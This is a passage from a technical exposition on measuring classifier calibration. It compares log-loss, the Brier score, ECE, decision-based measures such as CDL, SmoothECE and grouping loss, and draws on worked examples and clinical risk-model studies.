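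Assigning zero probability to an event that can happen is a different kind of error from being a few points off, because it treats the event as impossible. Popordanoska and colleagues use information theory to argue that KL divergence is a more principled measure than squared error. Squared error treats probabilities as points in unbounded space, although they can't go below zero and must add up to 1.

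Log-loss and the Brier score differ most in how they treat rare events. Suppose an event happens in 1 percent of cases and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.0001, too low by a factor of 100. The squared gap is 0.0001, the same as for a prediction of 0.5001 when the frequency is 0.51. The KL calibration error is 0.036 for the rare event and 0.0002 for the common one. Someone who screens for a rare disease has good reason to want the first error penalized much more than the second, and for them an occasional infinite log-loss is a useful warning. The Brier score is safer for comparing classifiers on a small test set, where one mislabelled case could decide the result.

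## What each measure says about the cost of decisions

Classifier B scores slightly worse than the coin-tosser D on log-loss but much better on the Brier score. The right ranking depends on what people do with the probabilities and how harmful their mistakes are. Every proper loss for two classes is a weighted total of this harm over users with different priorities, and log-loss and the Brier score differ only in the weight they give each user.

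### Costs and thresholds

Take a decision with two options, such as treating a patient or not. Treating a healthy patient is a false alarm and costs $c$. Failing to treat a sick one is a missed positive and costs $1-c$. Right decisions cost nothing. If the patient is sick with probability $q$, treatment has an expected cost of $c(1-q)$ and no treatment has an expected cost of $(1-c)q$. The difference is

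$$c(1-q)-(1-c)q=c-q,$$

so treatment is cheaper when $q$ is above $c$. Someone who trusts the classifier therefore acts when $f(x)$ reaches the threshold $c$.

Making the two costs add up to 1 only sets the unit of cost. If a false alarm costs $a$ and a missed positive costs $b$, the threshold is $a/(a+b)$ and every cost below is multiplied by $a+b$. A doctor who considers a missed disease four times as bad as a needless treatment has a threshold of $1/5$.

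At a threshold of $c=1/2$, both kinds of mistake cost one half, so the average cost is half the share of wrong decisions. The 0/1 test error is therefore twice the cost at that threshold, as *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) points out. A user with a threshold of 0.2 can learn little from the test error.

### Proper losses as sums over thresholds

Log-loss covers all thresholds at once. Consider a positive case with prediction $f$. Users with thresholds above $f$ don't act, and each of them pays $1-c$. Users with lower thresholds act and pay nothing. Giving threshold $c$ the weight $1/(c(1-c))$ and adding up the costs gives

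$$\int_f^1\frac{1-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc=\int_f^1\frac{dc}{c}=-\ln f.$$

On a negative case, the users with thresholds up to $f$ pay $c$ each, and the total is

$$\int_0^f\frac{c}{c(1-c)}\,dc=-\ln(1-f).$$

These are the two log-loss formulas. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score in the same way, because $\int_f^1 2(1-c)\,dc=(1-f)^2$ and $\int_0^f 2c\,dc=f^2$.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits Schervish with the general result that every proper loss is a weighted mixture of costs at different thresholds. The weight at threshold $c$ is the curvature at $c$ of the arch from the previous section, which plots an honest forecaster's expected loss against the true probability. For the 0/1 error, the arch is two straight lines that meet at one half, so all the weight is on that threshold.

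The Brier score is twice the expected cost for a user whose threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Log-loss instead spreads its weight evenly over the log odds of the threshold, so thresholds from 0.01 to 0.1 get slightly more total weight than those from 0.1 to 0.5. Under the Brier score, they get less than a quarter as much. Log-loss is infinite if the classifier gives zero probability to an event that happens, because users miss the event however low their thresholds are, and the weights on those low thresholds add up to infinity.

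The measures disagree over B and D because B is better at some decision thresholds and worse at others. B's outputs for the positive class are 0.01, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.99, so every user with a threshold between 0.05 and 0.95 makes the same decisions. These produce 100 missed positives and 100 false alarms per 1,000 cases, for an average cost of $0.1(1-c)+0.1c=0.1$. With D's constant 0.5, a user with a threshold below one half always acts, at a cost of $c/2$, and a user with a higher one never acts, at a cost of $(1-c)/2$. B is therefore better for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8. It is worse between 0.01 and 0.2 and between 0.8 and 0.99, and log-loss gives those outer thresholds enough weight to put D ahead.

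An analyst who knows roughly which thresholds matter can choose the weights accordingly. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) treats the weights as a distribution of thresholds for one use of the model. Clipping the predictions to a range before scoring them is a simple way to confine a loss to that range. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that the clipped loss is still proper, though no longer strictly proper, because how far a prediction lies outside the range doesn't affect decisions made at thresholds within it. Clipping to between 0.2 and 0.8 makes B's outputs identical to C's. The log-losses are then 0.486 for A, 0.500 for B and C, and 0.693 for D, so B does clearly better than D.

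### Miscalibration costs at most the ECE

ECE is not a total of decision costs, but it limits how much a user can lose by taking miscalibrated probabilities literally. Consider all the cases with prediction $f$, and let $C$ be the true frequency of the positive class among them. Recalibration would replace $f$ by $C$, which changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the two. When it does, the difference between the two options is $|C-c|$, by the calculation above with $q=C$. A threshold between $f$ and $C$ can be no farther from $C$ than $f$ is, so

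$$\text{extra cost}=\begin{cases}|C-c| & \text{if } c \text{ lies between } f \text{ and } C\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\quad\le\ |f-C|.$$

Averaging over all predictions gives the bound:

$$\text{extra cost at threshold } c\ \le\ \mathbb E|f(X)-C|=\text{ECE}\qquad\text{for every } c.$$

If the two kinds of mistake have costs $a$ and $b$, recalibrating a two-class classifier can lower the average cost of its decisions by at most $(a+b)\times\text{ECE}$. For test error, both costs are 1, so recalibration can lower it by at most twice the ECE.

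The proof requires the positive-class version of ECE. The earlier classifier has an ECE of 0.1 for the positive class but zero for confidence. A user with a threshold of 0.85 acts on the half of the cases with a prediction of 0.9, but only 80% of them are positive. This adds a cost of 0.05 for each of those cases, or 0.025 on average over all cases. A bound based on the confidence version would wrongly rule out this extra cost.

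The actual extra cost is often far below the limit. B has an ECE of 0.17, but its largest extra cost at any threshold is about 0.075, for users with thresholds just above 0.05 or at 0.95. *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021) restates a theorem by Langford and Zadrozny which implies that the mean squared gap equals twice the extra cost integrated over all thresholds. B's mean squared gap is 0.035, so its extra cost averaged over all thresholds is about 0.018 per case.

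### When to refer a case to a person

Suppose a company can either let a classifier decide a case or refer it to a person who always decides correctly. A wrong automatic decision costs 8 and a referral costs 1. At confidence $p$, an automatic decision is expected to cost $8(1-p)$, which is below 1 when $p$ is above 0.875. The company therefore refers every case with lower confidence. Similar arithmetic applies to language-model tests that penalise wrong answers more than abstentions.

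With classifier A, the company automates the half of cases with confidence 0.9, at a cost of $8\times0.1=0.8$ per case, and refers the other half at a cost of 1 each, so it pays 0.9 per case on average. B's confidence is always above 0.875, so the company refers nothing and pays $8\times0.2=1.6$ per case. With C or D, it refers every case and pays 1 per case.

| Cost of a referral | Refer below confidence | A | B | C | D |
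|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.969 | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish A from B because both name the same classes, and the company is deciding whether to rely on the named class at all. Accuracy determines the costs only in the last row, where referral is so expensive that the company never refers a case when using A, B or C.

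ECE detects B's problem. The confidence version of ECE is the correct one for this decision because confidence is the predicted probability that the predicted class is right. Automating a wrong decision costs 7 more than referring it, and referring a right one costs 1 more than automating it. The extra cost is therefore at most $8\times0.17=1.36$, and the actual extra cost is $1.6-0.9=0.7$.

But ECE cannot rank A above D, because both score zero. It doesn't measure how well A separates the safer half of the cases from the riskier half. Log-loss rewards that separation, and its ranking of A, C, D, B matches the ranking by cost when a referral costs 1. When a referral costs 2, D is the most expensive of the four, so the log-loss ranking is wrong for this company.

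Temperature scaling helps B less than one might expect from its new ECE of 0.05. The rescaled confidences are 0.86 and 0.76, both below the threshold of 0.875, so the company now refers everything and pays 1.0. That is still 0.1 more than necessary. The cases with a confidence of 0.86 have a true hit rate of 0.9, which is above the threshold, so the company didn't need to refer them.

### Calibration measures defined by decisions

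In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) proposed Calibration Decision Loss (CDL), which measures miscalibration by the payoff it causes decision-makers to lose. CDL is the largest gain in average payoff that recalibration could bring to anyone who takes the predictions literally, across all decision tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any number of possible actions.

In one of their examples, a forecaster predicts rain with probability 0.4 on half of the days and 0.6 on the others, while the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8. The ECE is 0.2, yet someone who takes an umbrella at 0.5 or above loses nothing, because each prediction is on the same side of 0.5 as its true frequency. But someone with a threshold of 0.4, for example, also carries an umbrella on the days when rain has a frequency of only 0.2, which adds an average loss of 0.1 per day on the scale where the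 two costs add up to 1.

Hu and Wu show that

$$\text{ECE}^2\le\text{CDL}\le 2\,\text{ECE}.$$

The lower bound comes from a single task, in which the user reports a probability and receives one minus the squared error. Recalibration raises the average payoff in this task by exactly the mean squared gap, which is at least $\text{ECE}^2$. The upper bound holds because every task with bounded payoffs is a weighted combination of two-action threshold tasks. The factor of 2 comes from the change in units, since a task with a threshold of one half and payoffs of 0 and 1 has twice the costs used above.

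CDL can be close to the lower bound when a classifier outputs many different probabilities. Suppose it outputs 100 evenly spaced values equally often, and each is off by 0.1. All 100 contribute to the ECE, which is 0.1, but for a user with a threshold of one half, only the roughly 20 values within 0.1 of the threshold can change a decision, and the average extra loss is at most 0.01. The gap between CDL and ECE also matters when an adversary chooses the outcomes being forecast. Hu and Wu give an algorithm whose expected CDL after $T$ rounds is of order $\log T/\sqrt T$, whereas Qiao and Valiant proved that no algorithm can make ECE shrink faster than $T^{-0.472}$.

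An earlier measure, the U-calibration error of Kleinberg and others, compares the user's payoff with that of the best constant prediction rather than that of the recalibrated predictions. It can be zero even when the predictions are miscalibrated. For example, if a forecaster says 0.25 before events that never happen and 0.75 before events that always do, no user would do better with a constant 0.5. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) notes that a vanishing U-calibration error still guarantees that no user regrets following the predictions instead of always taking the same action.

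A practical drawback of CDL is that it can stay above zero on samples from a perfectly calibrated classifier. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which calibrated predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The predictions in any finite sample all differ, so a recalibration chosen in hindsight can replace each one with its outcome. The sample's CDL is then at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true value is zero. The paper proves that no measure can both shrink to zero on samples from a calibrated classifier and limit the losses of everyone who acts on the exact predictions.

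One response is to consider only recalibrations that keep the predictions in order. Rossellini and others do this with cutoff calibration error, which is easy to estimate but can miss errors that only reordering the predictions would correct. Bairaktari and colleagues instead ask users to round the predictions to a grid before acting. A user who does this loses at most four times the value of their measure, soft-binned CDL. For calibrated predictions, the sampling error of soft-binned CDL is at most of order $\log T/\sqrt T$ on $T$ test cases, compared with $T^{-1/3}$ for a binned ECE with the best number of bins.

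That advantage appears only in very large samples. If we ignore the unknown constants, $\log T/\sqrt T$ is 0.092 for 10,000 cases and $T^{-1/3}$ is 0.046, and the first becomes smaller only above about 24 million cases. The better argument for the new measure at ordinary sample sizes is that Bairaktari and colleagues found in experiments that it had the smallest estimation variance in most of their settings. An analyst who knows the user's costs needs none of these measures and can average the cost of the resulting decisions over the test cases.

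### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers usually judge how well a risk model ranks patients by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event received a higher predicted risk than one who doesn't. Any distortion that keeps the patients in order leaves the AUC unchanged. To judge decisions, many researchers use net benefit, which counts true positives (TP) and subtracts false positives (FP), weighted by the odds of the threshold:

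$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{TP}}{n}-\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{\text{FP}}{n}=\pi-\frac{\text{average cost at } c}{1-c}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of patients with the event. The second form shows that, at a fixed threshold, net benefit and cost give the same ranking of models.

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated 500,000 patients per setting and distorted correct risks without changing their order. Miscalibration lowered net benefit in every case, sometimes below that of the default policies of treating everyone or treating no one. Risks that were too extreme could be worse than these defaults at thresholds on both sides of the event rate, as with classifier B. Risks that were too moderate never were, because a prediction between the event rate and the true risk crosses a threshold only if the true risk does too, so any departure from the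 default policy is justified.

Collins and Altman (2012), in *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, found harm of this kind with real patients. They used the records of 2,084,445 people aged 30 to 84 from 364 general practices, followed between 1994 and 2008, of whom 93,564 had a first cardiovascular event in that time. They compared two ways of predicting ten-year risk: QRISK2, developed on British data, and a version of the American Framingham equation adapted by the British health institute NICE, which had recommended the equation until 2010. Doctors regarded a predicted risk of 20 percent or more as high.

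The Framingham version ranked patients nearly as well as QRISK2, with an AUC about 0.02 lower, but it overestimated men's risk by about five percentage points at almost every age. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) report in *Calibration* that at the 20 percent threshold the Framingham version would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 would select 110. Collins and Altman found that the Framingham version had no net benefit at this threshold for men or women. For men, QRISK2's net benefit was higher, equivalent to finding five more cases per 1,000 with no increase in unnecessary treatment.

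A rough calculation suggests that miscalibration could account for a loss of this size. If the 110 men are among the 206, the Framingham version selects 96 more men per 1,000. If their true risks lie at most five points below the threshold, the extra loss is at most $0.096\times0.05=0.0048$ per man, or six cases per 1,000 in net benefit. Collins and Altman also found that the Framingham version with a 20 percent threshold selected about as many men as QRISK2 with a 15 percent threshold, and that about as many of them had later events. Some of the difference may still come from QRISK2's better ranking. The study applied the thresholds to past records, so it measured the decisions each model would have led to, not the health of patients treated on a model's advice.

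A model and its recalibrated version rank patients in the same order, so comparing them shows the effect of calibration alone. Van Calster and Vickers made this comparison with a model that predicts whether lymph nodes contain only benign tissue after chemotherapy for testicular cancer. If they do, surgery brings no benefit. The model was fitted to 150 Norwegian patients and tested on 315 from Indiana, where benign tissue was about half as common. The AUC was still 0.77, but the predictions were so extreme that their log odds needed shrinking by nearly half. At thresholds up to 0.15 the model was worse than assuming benign tissue in everyone, and between 0.65 and 0.90 it was worse than assuming it in no one. Recalibration removed both problems, although the correction was fitted and tested on the same 315 patients, which favours the corrected model.

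*Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* compared models on separate test data from a Norwegian population study. A Framingham model for high blood pressure ranked people about as well as newly developed models but overestimated their risk, and its net benefit was negative at higher thresholds. A simple recalibration that preserved the ranking brought its net benefit close to that of the best new model. Even a model that does better than treating everyone or no one can lose net benefit through miscalibration. In *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, Mishra, McClelland and colleagues cite such a model, which would have done substantially better after recalibration.

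## What an ECE of zero does not guarantee

Recalibration cannot improve a two-class classifier whose ECE is zero, but the classifier's probabilities may still be wrong for every case. With three or more classes, recalibration can still greatly improve a classifier whose ECE is zero. ECE can also jump when the predictions hardly change. These limits follow from the definition of ECE, so more test data would not remove them.

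### Different cases behind the same probability

A calibrated probability can be an average over different cases, as with the rain forecaster who always said 0.7. Suppose a classifier gives a group of patients a disease probability of 0.8, but given everything in their records, half have a true probability of 0.6 and the other half 1.0. Test error doesn't reflect the difference, because predicting the disease is the best guess for both halves.

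The difference matters to a doctor who treats patients when their predicted probability is above 0.7, and who therefore treats everyone in this group. For the patients at 0.6, treatment has an expected loss 0.1 higher than no treatment, on a scale where the losses from the two kinds of mistake add up to 1. Averaged over the whole group, the extra loss is 0.05 per patient. ECE limits only the loss that recalibration could remove, and recalibration can't remove this one because it replaces 0.8 with the same number for both halves of the group.

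Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, split this problem off from the rest of the loss. Write $Q$ for the true class probabilities given the input. The calibrated score $C$ is the average of $Q$ over all cases with the same prediction, and the refinement error of log-loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb E[H(C)]=\underbrace{\mathbb E\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,C)\right]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\left[H(Q)\right]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}.$$

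Grouping loss is zero only if all cases with the same prediction have the same true probabilities. Irreducible loss is the loss a classifier would still incur if it output the true probabilities. For the patients at 0.8, the refinement error of 0.50 consists of 0.16 grouping loss and 0.34 irreducible loss. Under the two-class Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of $Q$ among cases with the same prediction, which is 0.04 for these patients.

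Kull and Flach give an example with eight test cases. Two have a true probability of 1 for the positive class, and the other six have 0.5. A model gives 0.9 to four cases, including the two certain ones, and 0.3 to the rest. The true frequencies in these groups are 0.75 and 0.5. Replacing the outputs with these frequencies calibrates the model and lowers the log-loss from 0.717 to 0.628, but the true probabilities would score 0.520. The remaining difference of 0.108 is grouping loss, which only a model that uses a feature identifying the two certain cases can remove. This model does not use that feature.

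### Estimating grouping loss

Test data rarely reveal $Q$, because each input usually appears once, with one outcome. Data sets in which many people label the same image are an exception. A tutorial in ICLR Blogposts describes DistCE, a measure for such data sets that compares the predicted probabilities for each image with the share of votes each class received. But vote shares measure how much people disagree about an image, which may differ from how likely each class is to be correct.

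Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, estimate a lower bound on grouping loss from ordinary labels. They divide cases with similar confidence into regions according to their inputs. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.7 on the cases in two regions of equal size, and is right on 60 percent of them in one region and 80 percent in the other. Its probability of being right then has a variance of at least 0.01 across those cases. The variance may be higher, because cases can also differ within a region.

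Perez-Lebel and colleagues find the regions by fitting a decision tree to half of the data, using the values in the network's last hidden layer. They then measure the accuracy in each region on the other half. Two effects would make the uncorrected estimate too high. Accuracy in small regions varies by chance, with a variance of $0.7\times0.3/30=0.007$ for regions of 30 cases with a true hit rate of 0.7. Binning also mixes neighbouring confidence levels, whose hit rates ought to differ. The researchers subtract an estimate of each effect.

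They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They found little or no grouping loss on the ImageNet validation photographs, but most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions. One network, ConvNeXt Tiny, was calibrated on ImageNet-R after isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from confidence to accuracy, but it was still strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another.

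Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a similar pattern with BART, a language model they fine-tuned to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic. They found no evidence of grouping loss on the five topics used for fine-tuning, but did find it on five new topics.

The positive results are stronger evidence than the near-zero ones, because a lower bound near zero is compatible with a large grouping loss. The decision tree uses only what the last hidden layer encodes, so it cannot detect differences between inputs that the network has discarded. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust an average calibration score on unfamiliar inputs. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and others proposed multicalibration, a stricter requirement that predictions be calibrated within every subgroup that an algorithm can identify efficiently.

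### Confidence, classwise and full calibration

With many classes, researchers distinguish three definitions of calibration, and the usual ECE tests only the first:

- Confidence calibration, also called top-class or top-label calibration, requires that the predicted class is right in a share $c$ of the cases with confidence $c$: $\mathbb P(Y=\hat y\mid\hat p=c)=c$.
- Classwise calibration requires the same of each class separately, whether or not it is the predicted one: $\mathbb P(Y=k\mid p(k)=s)=s$ for every class $k$.
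- Full calibration requires every class to have its stated frequency among the cases with the same complete set of probabilities: $\mathbb P(Y=k\mid p=(s_1,\dots,s_K))=s_k$ for every class $k$.

The earlier classifier that always output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) had confidence calibration but neither of the others. A classifier can even have both confidence and classwise calibration without being fully calibrated. Suppose a car's camera system distinguishes an empty road, an animal and a person, and makes each of these six predictions equally often:

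| Predicted: empty, animal, person | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0, 0.4 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 |

The confidence is always 0.6, and the predicted class is right 60 percent of the time, so the ECE is zero. Classwise calibration also holds. For example, the predicted probability of the class "person" is 0.1 in the first and third rows, where the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1. The errors cancel in the same way for every class and every predicted value. But in no row do all three predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, and in the first row a person is twice as likely as predicted. The KL calibration error is 0.086, and recalibration using all three probabilities could remove it entirely.

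With two classes, classwise and full calibration are the same. With three or more, classwise calibration guarantees confidence calibration only where the confidence is above one half. This is because a class with a probability above one half is always the predicted class, but a class with a probability of 0.4 may not be.

Researchers rarely test full calibration, because the test requires many cases with the same complete prediction. If probabilities came only in tenths, there would be 66 possible predictions for three classes and 92,378 for ten. Even classwise calibration is hard to test when there are many classes. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues limited their study to the confidence. Log-loss is easy to compute with any number of classes, but separating out its calibration term also requires many cases with the same complete prediction.

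### A jump from zero to 0.49

Suppose two inputs, $a$ and $b$, are equally common, and $a$ is always negative while $b$ is always positive. A classifier that outputs 0.5 for both has an ECE of zero, a test error of 50 percent and a log-loss of 0.693. If its output changes to 0.49 on $a$ and 0.51 on $b$, every decision is right and the log-loss falls to $-\ln0.51=0.673$. But the ECE rises to 0.49, because each output differs by 0.49 from the actual fraction of positives, which is 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$.

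A smaller shift makes the jump in ECE larger. If the outputs are $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ and $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, the ECE is $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, which approaches one half as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but at $\varepsilon=0$ the ECE is zero. ECE is therefore discontinuous. Log-loss changes smoothly because its two parts, refinement error and calibration error, jump in opposite directions. A shift of $\varepsilon=0.01$ lowers the log-loss only from 0.693, which is all refinement error, to 0.673, which is all calibration error.

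The jump occurs because the constant output puts $a$ and $b$ in one group, where their errors cancel, and even the slightest difference in output separates them. Similarly, if the classifier gave 0.799 to the patients at 0.8 whose true probability is 0.6, and 0.801 to the others at 0.8, its ECE would rise from zero to 0.199, even though its output would now distinguish the two halves. Splitting a group whose members all have the same true probability doesn't cause a jump.

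Binned ECE can be zero even when predictions are miscalibrated, depending on where the bin boundaries fall. Suppose a classifier assigns a positive-class probability of 0.49 to half the examples, all of them negative, and 0.51 to the other half, all positive. With fifteen equal-width bins, both predictions fall in the same bin and the binned ECE is zero. With ten bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the binned ECE is 0.49.

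Whether the jump is a fault depends on what ECE is used for. An output of 0.51 is a poor probability for an event that is certain, and recalibration could now replace it with 1. This would reduce the average loss of a user with a threshold of 0.6 by 0.2 per case. The same user makes the same bad decisions with the constant classifier, but recalibration cannot help there because both inputs have the same output. The jump is therefore appropriate if ECE is meant as an upper bound on what recalibration could gain. But ECE is misleading as a measure of how far to trust the predictions, because it gives very different scores to nearly identical predictions and gives the better score to the useless ones.

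### Distance to the nearest calibrated classifier

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, propose a measure without the jump. They ask how far the predictions would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated:

$$\text{dCE}(f)=\min_{g\text{ calibrated}}\mathbb E\,|f(X)-g(X)|.$$

A calibrated classifier outputs the true frequency of each group of inputs that it treats alike, so there is one candidate $g$ for each way of grouping the inputs. With two inputs, one candidate outputs one half for both, and the other outputs 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. The shifted classifier is 0.01 away from the first and 0.49 from the second, so its distance from calibration is 0.01.

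ECE is the distance to the candidate that keeps the classifier's own groups, which is 0.49 for the shifted classifier. The distance from calibration is the distance to the nearest candidate, so it can never be larger than ECE. A low ECE therefore guarantees that the predictions are close to calibrated ones, but a high ECE does not show that they are far away. Using the distance from calibration removes the jump but doesn't reward informative predictions, since the constant classifier still scores zero.

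The distance is hard to measure because it depends on the inputs as well as on the predictions and outcomes. For example, in a case adapted from a proof by Błasiok and colleagues, a classifier outputs 0.45 on half of the cases and 0.55 on the other half, but the true frequencies are 0.55 and 0.45 respectively.

In one version of the example, 90 percent of the cases have a true probability of one half. The outcomes of the other 10 percent are certain, and the classifier outputs 0.45 for the positive ones and 0.55 for the negative ones. Swapping these two outputs for the certain cases makes the classifier calibrated. The swap changes a tenth of the predictions by 0.1, so the distance to the nearest calibrated classifier is at most 0.01. In the other version, all cases with the same output have the same true probability. The nearest calibrated classifier then outputs one half for every case,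 at a distance of 0.05.

Predictions and outcomes have the same distribution in both versions, so no measure that uses only these can distinguish a distance of 0.01 from one of 0.05. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the best such measures can determine the distance only up to a square, so they may not distinguish a distance of order $\alpha$ from one of order $\alpha^2$.

Binned ECE does not meet this standard, because errors of opposite sign can cancel within a bin. Błasiok and colleagues recommend adding the average bin width to get an upper limit on the distance from calibration. Ignoring sampling error, if binned ECE is 0.02 with ten bins of width 0.1, the distance is at most 0.12.

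### SmoothECE

Another approach is to let neighbouring predictions share their errors. With two classes, ECE has an equivalent form:

$$\text{ECE}=\max_{-1\le w\le1}\mathbb E\left[w(f(X))\,(Y-f(X))\right].$$

The best function $w$ is 1 wherever the predictions are too low and −1 wherever they are too high. Smooth calibration error, which Kakade and Foster proposed in 2008, allows only functions that change by no more than the prediction does. For the shifted classifier, $w$ can differ by at most 0.02 between the predictions 0.49 and 0.51, so the smooth calibration error is $\tfrac12\times0.49\times0.02=0.0049$, compared with an ECE of 0.49.

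Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, developed a related measure that comes with its own reliability diagram. At each point $t$ on the probability scale, they average the differences between outcome and prediction, giving more weight to predictions near $t$. The weights $K_\sigma$ follow a bell curve of width $\sigma$, adjusted at the ends of the scale. They then add up the absolute values:

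$$\text{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\left|\,\mathbb E\left[K_\sigma(t,f(X))\,(Y-f(X))\right]\right|dt.$$

A larger width lets more errors cancel, so the value never rises as $\sigma$ grows. SmoothECE is the value at the one width where $\text{smECE}_\sigma=\sigma$, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a width. For the shifted classifier it is about 0.062. With outputs of 0.499 and 0.501 it is about 0.020, and it continues towards zero as the shift shrinks. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that

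$$\tfrac12\,\underline{\text{dCE}}\ \le\ \text{smECE}\ \le\ 2\sqrt{\underline{\text{dCE}}},$$

where $\underline{\text{dCE}}$ is the smallest distance from calibration that is compatible with the predictions and outcomes. It is about 0.01 for the shifted classifier, so these limits are 0.005 and 0.2.

SmoothECE can understate how much people who act on the predictions would gain from recalibration. The user with a threshold of 0.6 could still reduce their loss by 0.2 per case by recalibrating, more than three times the SmoothECE. *V-ECE*, by Berta and colleagues, notes that SmoothECE gives no one-sided bound on the ECE.

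Smoothing is also unnecessary for a forecaster who uses only multiples of ten percent, and Błasiok and Nakkiran consider it reasonable to use one bin for each stated value in that case. With many classes, they apply SmoothECE only to the confidence, so it misses errors in the other probabilities. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) objects that the diagrams made two recalibration methods harder to compare because they don't show sharpness, roughly how informative the predictions are. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a different measure, also called Smooth ECE, that smooths the outcomes with a fixed width of 0.01.

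### Does the jump affect real classifiers?

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (Muthu Chidambaram and others, 2024) works out where ECE is discontinuous and proposes a continuous alternative, logit-smoothed ECE. It adds random noise to the classifier's raw score, turns the noisy score back into a probability, and takes the ECE of the result. The noise makes nearby predictions overlap, so a tiny shift can no longer separate them completely. But it also means that even a perfectly calibrated classifier can score above zero. For example, a calibrated classifier that always outputs one half scores about 0.02 when the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1.

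They compared binned ECE and logit-smoothed ECE on trained classifiers for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The values were nearly equal. The two measures differed on a synthetic problem with two points, similar to the example with $a$ and $b$.

The agreement is good evidence that the binned ECEs of ordinary image classifiers are not artifacts of where the bin boundaries fall. It is weaker evidence about the exact ECE, because binning and noise both average over neighbouring predictions. Błasiok and colleagues expect a neural network's exact ECE to be far larger than its distance from calibration, because a network is likely to give every input a slightly different output. Suppose the outputs are distinct but all very close to 0.9, 90 percent of the cases are positive, and each input has a fixed class. The binned ECE is then about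 zero, but the exact ECE is about $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$. With a little noise, the logit-smoothed ECE would also be small, so its agreement with the binned ECE cannot rule out a much larger exact ECE.

The comparison also covered only image classifiers and only their confidence. The result may not hold for a small decision tree, which gives many different inputs exactly the same output, as in the synthetic problem. The agreement also doesn't rule out grouping loss or errors in the probabilities of classes other than the predicted one, because neither measure detects them.

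## Evidence from models whose true probabilities are known

Nobody knows the true class probabilities of a photograph, so researchers can only estimate calibration error and grouping loss on real data. With synthetic data, they can choose a rule that gives each input its class probabilities, draw the labels from those probabilities, and compare a classifier's output with the true probabilities for each input. For some simple rules and classifiers, they can also calculate the exact test error, log-loss and ECE from a few equations.

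### How two numbers give error and calibration

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, analyse logistic regression on a problem with two classes. Each input $x$ consists of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers. A hidden weight vector $w_\star$ turns them into a true score $z=w_\star\cdot x$, scaled to have variance 1, and the probability of the positive class is

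$$f_\star(x)=\Phi(z/\tau),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau$ sets the amount of noise. At $\tau=0.5$, someone who knew $w_\star$ would still be wrong on 14.8 percent of cases. At $\tau=2$ the figure is 35.2 percent.

The classifier has to learn from $n$ training cases. Logistic regression chooses the weights $\hat w$ that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\left(1+e^{-y_i\,\hat w\cdot x_i}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\hat w\|^2,$$

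with labels $y_i$ of 1 and −1. The first term is the log-loss on the training data. The second is a penalty on large weights, known as regularisation, whose strength is $\lambda$. The fitted score $s=\hat w\cdot x$ is the log odds of the prediction, so $f(x)=1/(1+e^{-s})$.

The equations are exact when $n$ and $d$ both grow without limit at a fixed ratio. If only $n$ grew, the sampling error in the weights would disappear, and so would the uncertainty from having too little data. At a fixed ratio, the sampling error remains, but its overall effect becomes the same for every training set.

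Because the inputs are normal, the true and fitted scores have a joint normal distribution. Two numbers describe it: the variance $q$ of the fitted score and its covariance $m$ with the true score. Clarté and colleagues obtain both by solving a set of equations that depend only on $n/d$, $\tau$ and $\lambda$. The test error follows from the correlation between the fitted score and the noisy score that decides the label:

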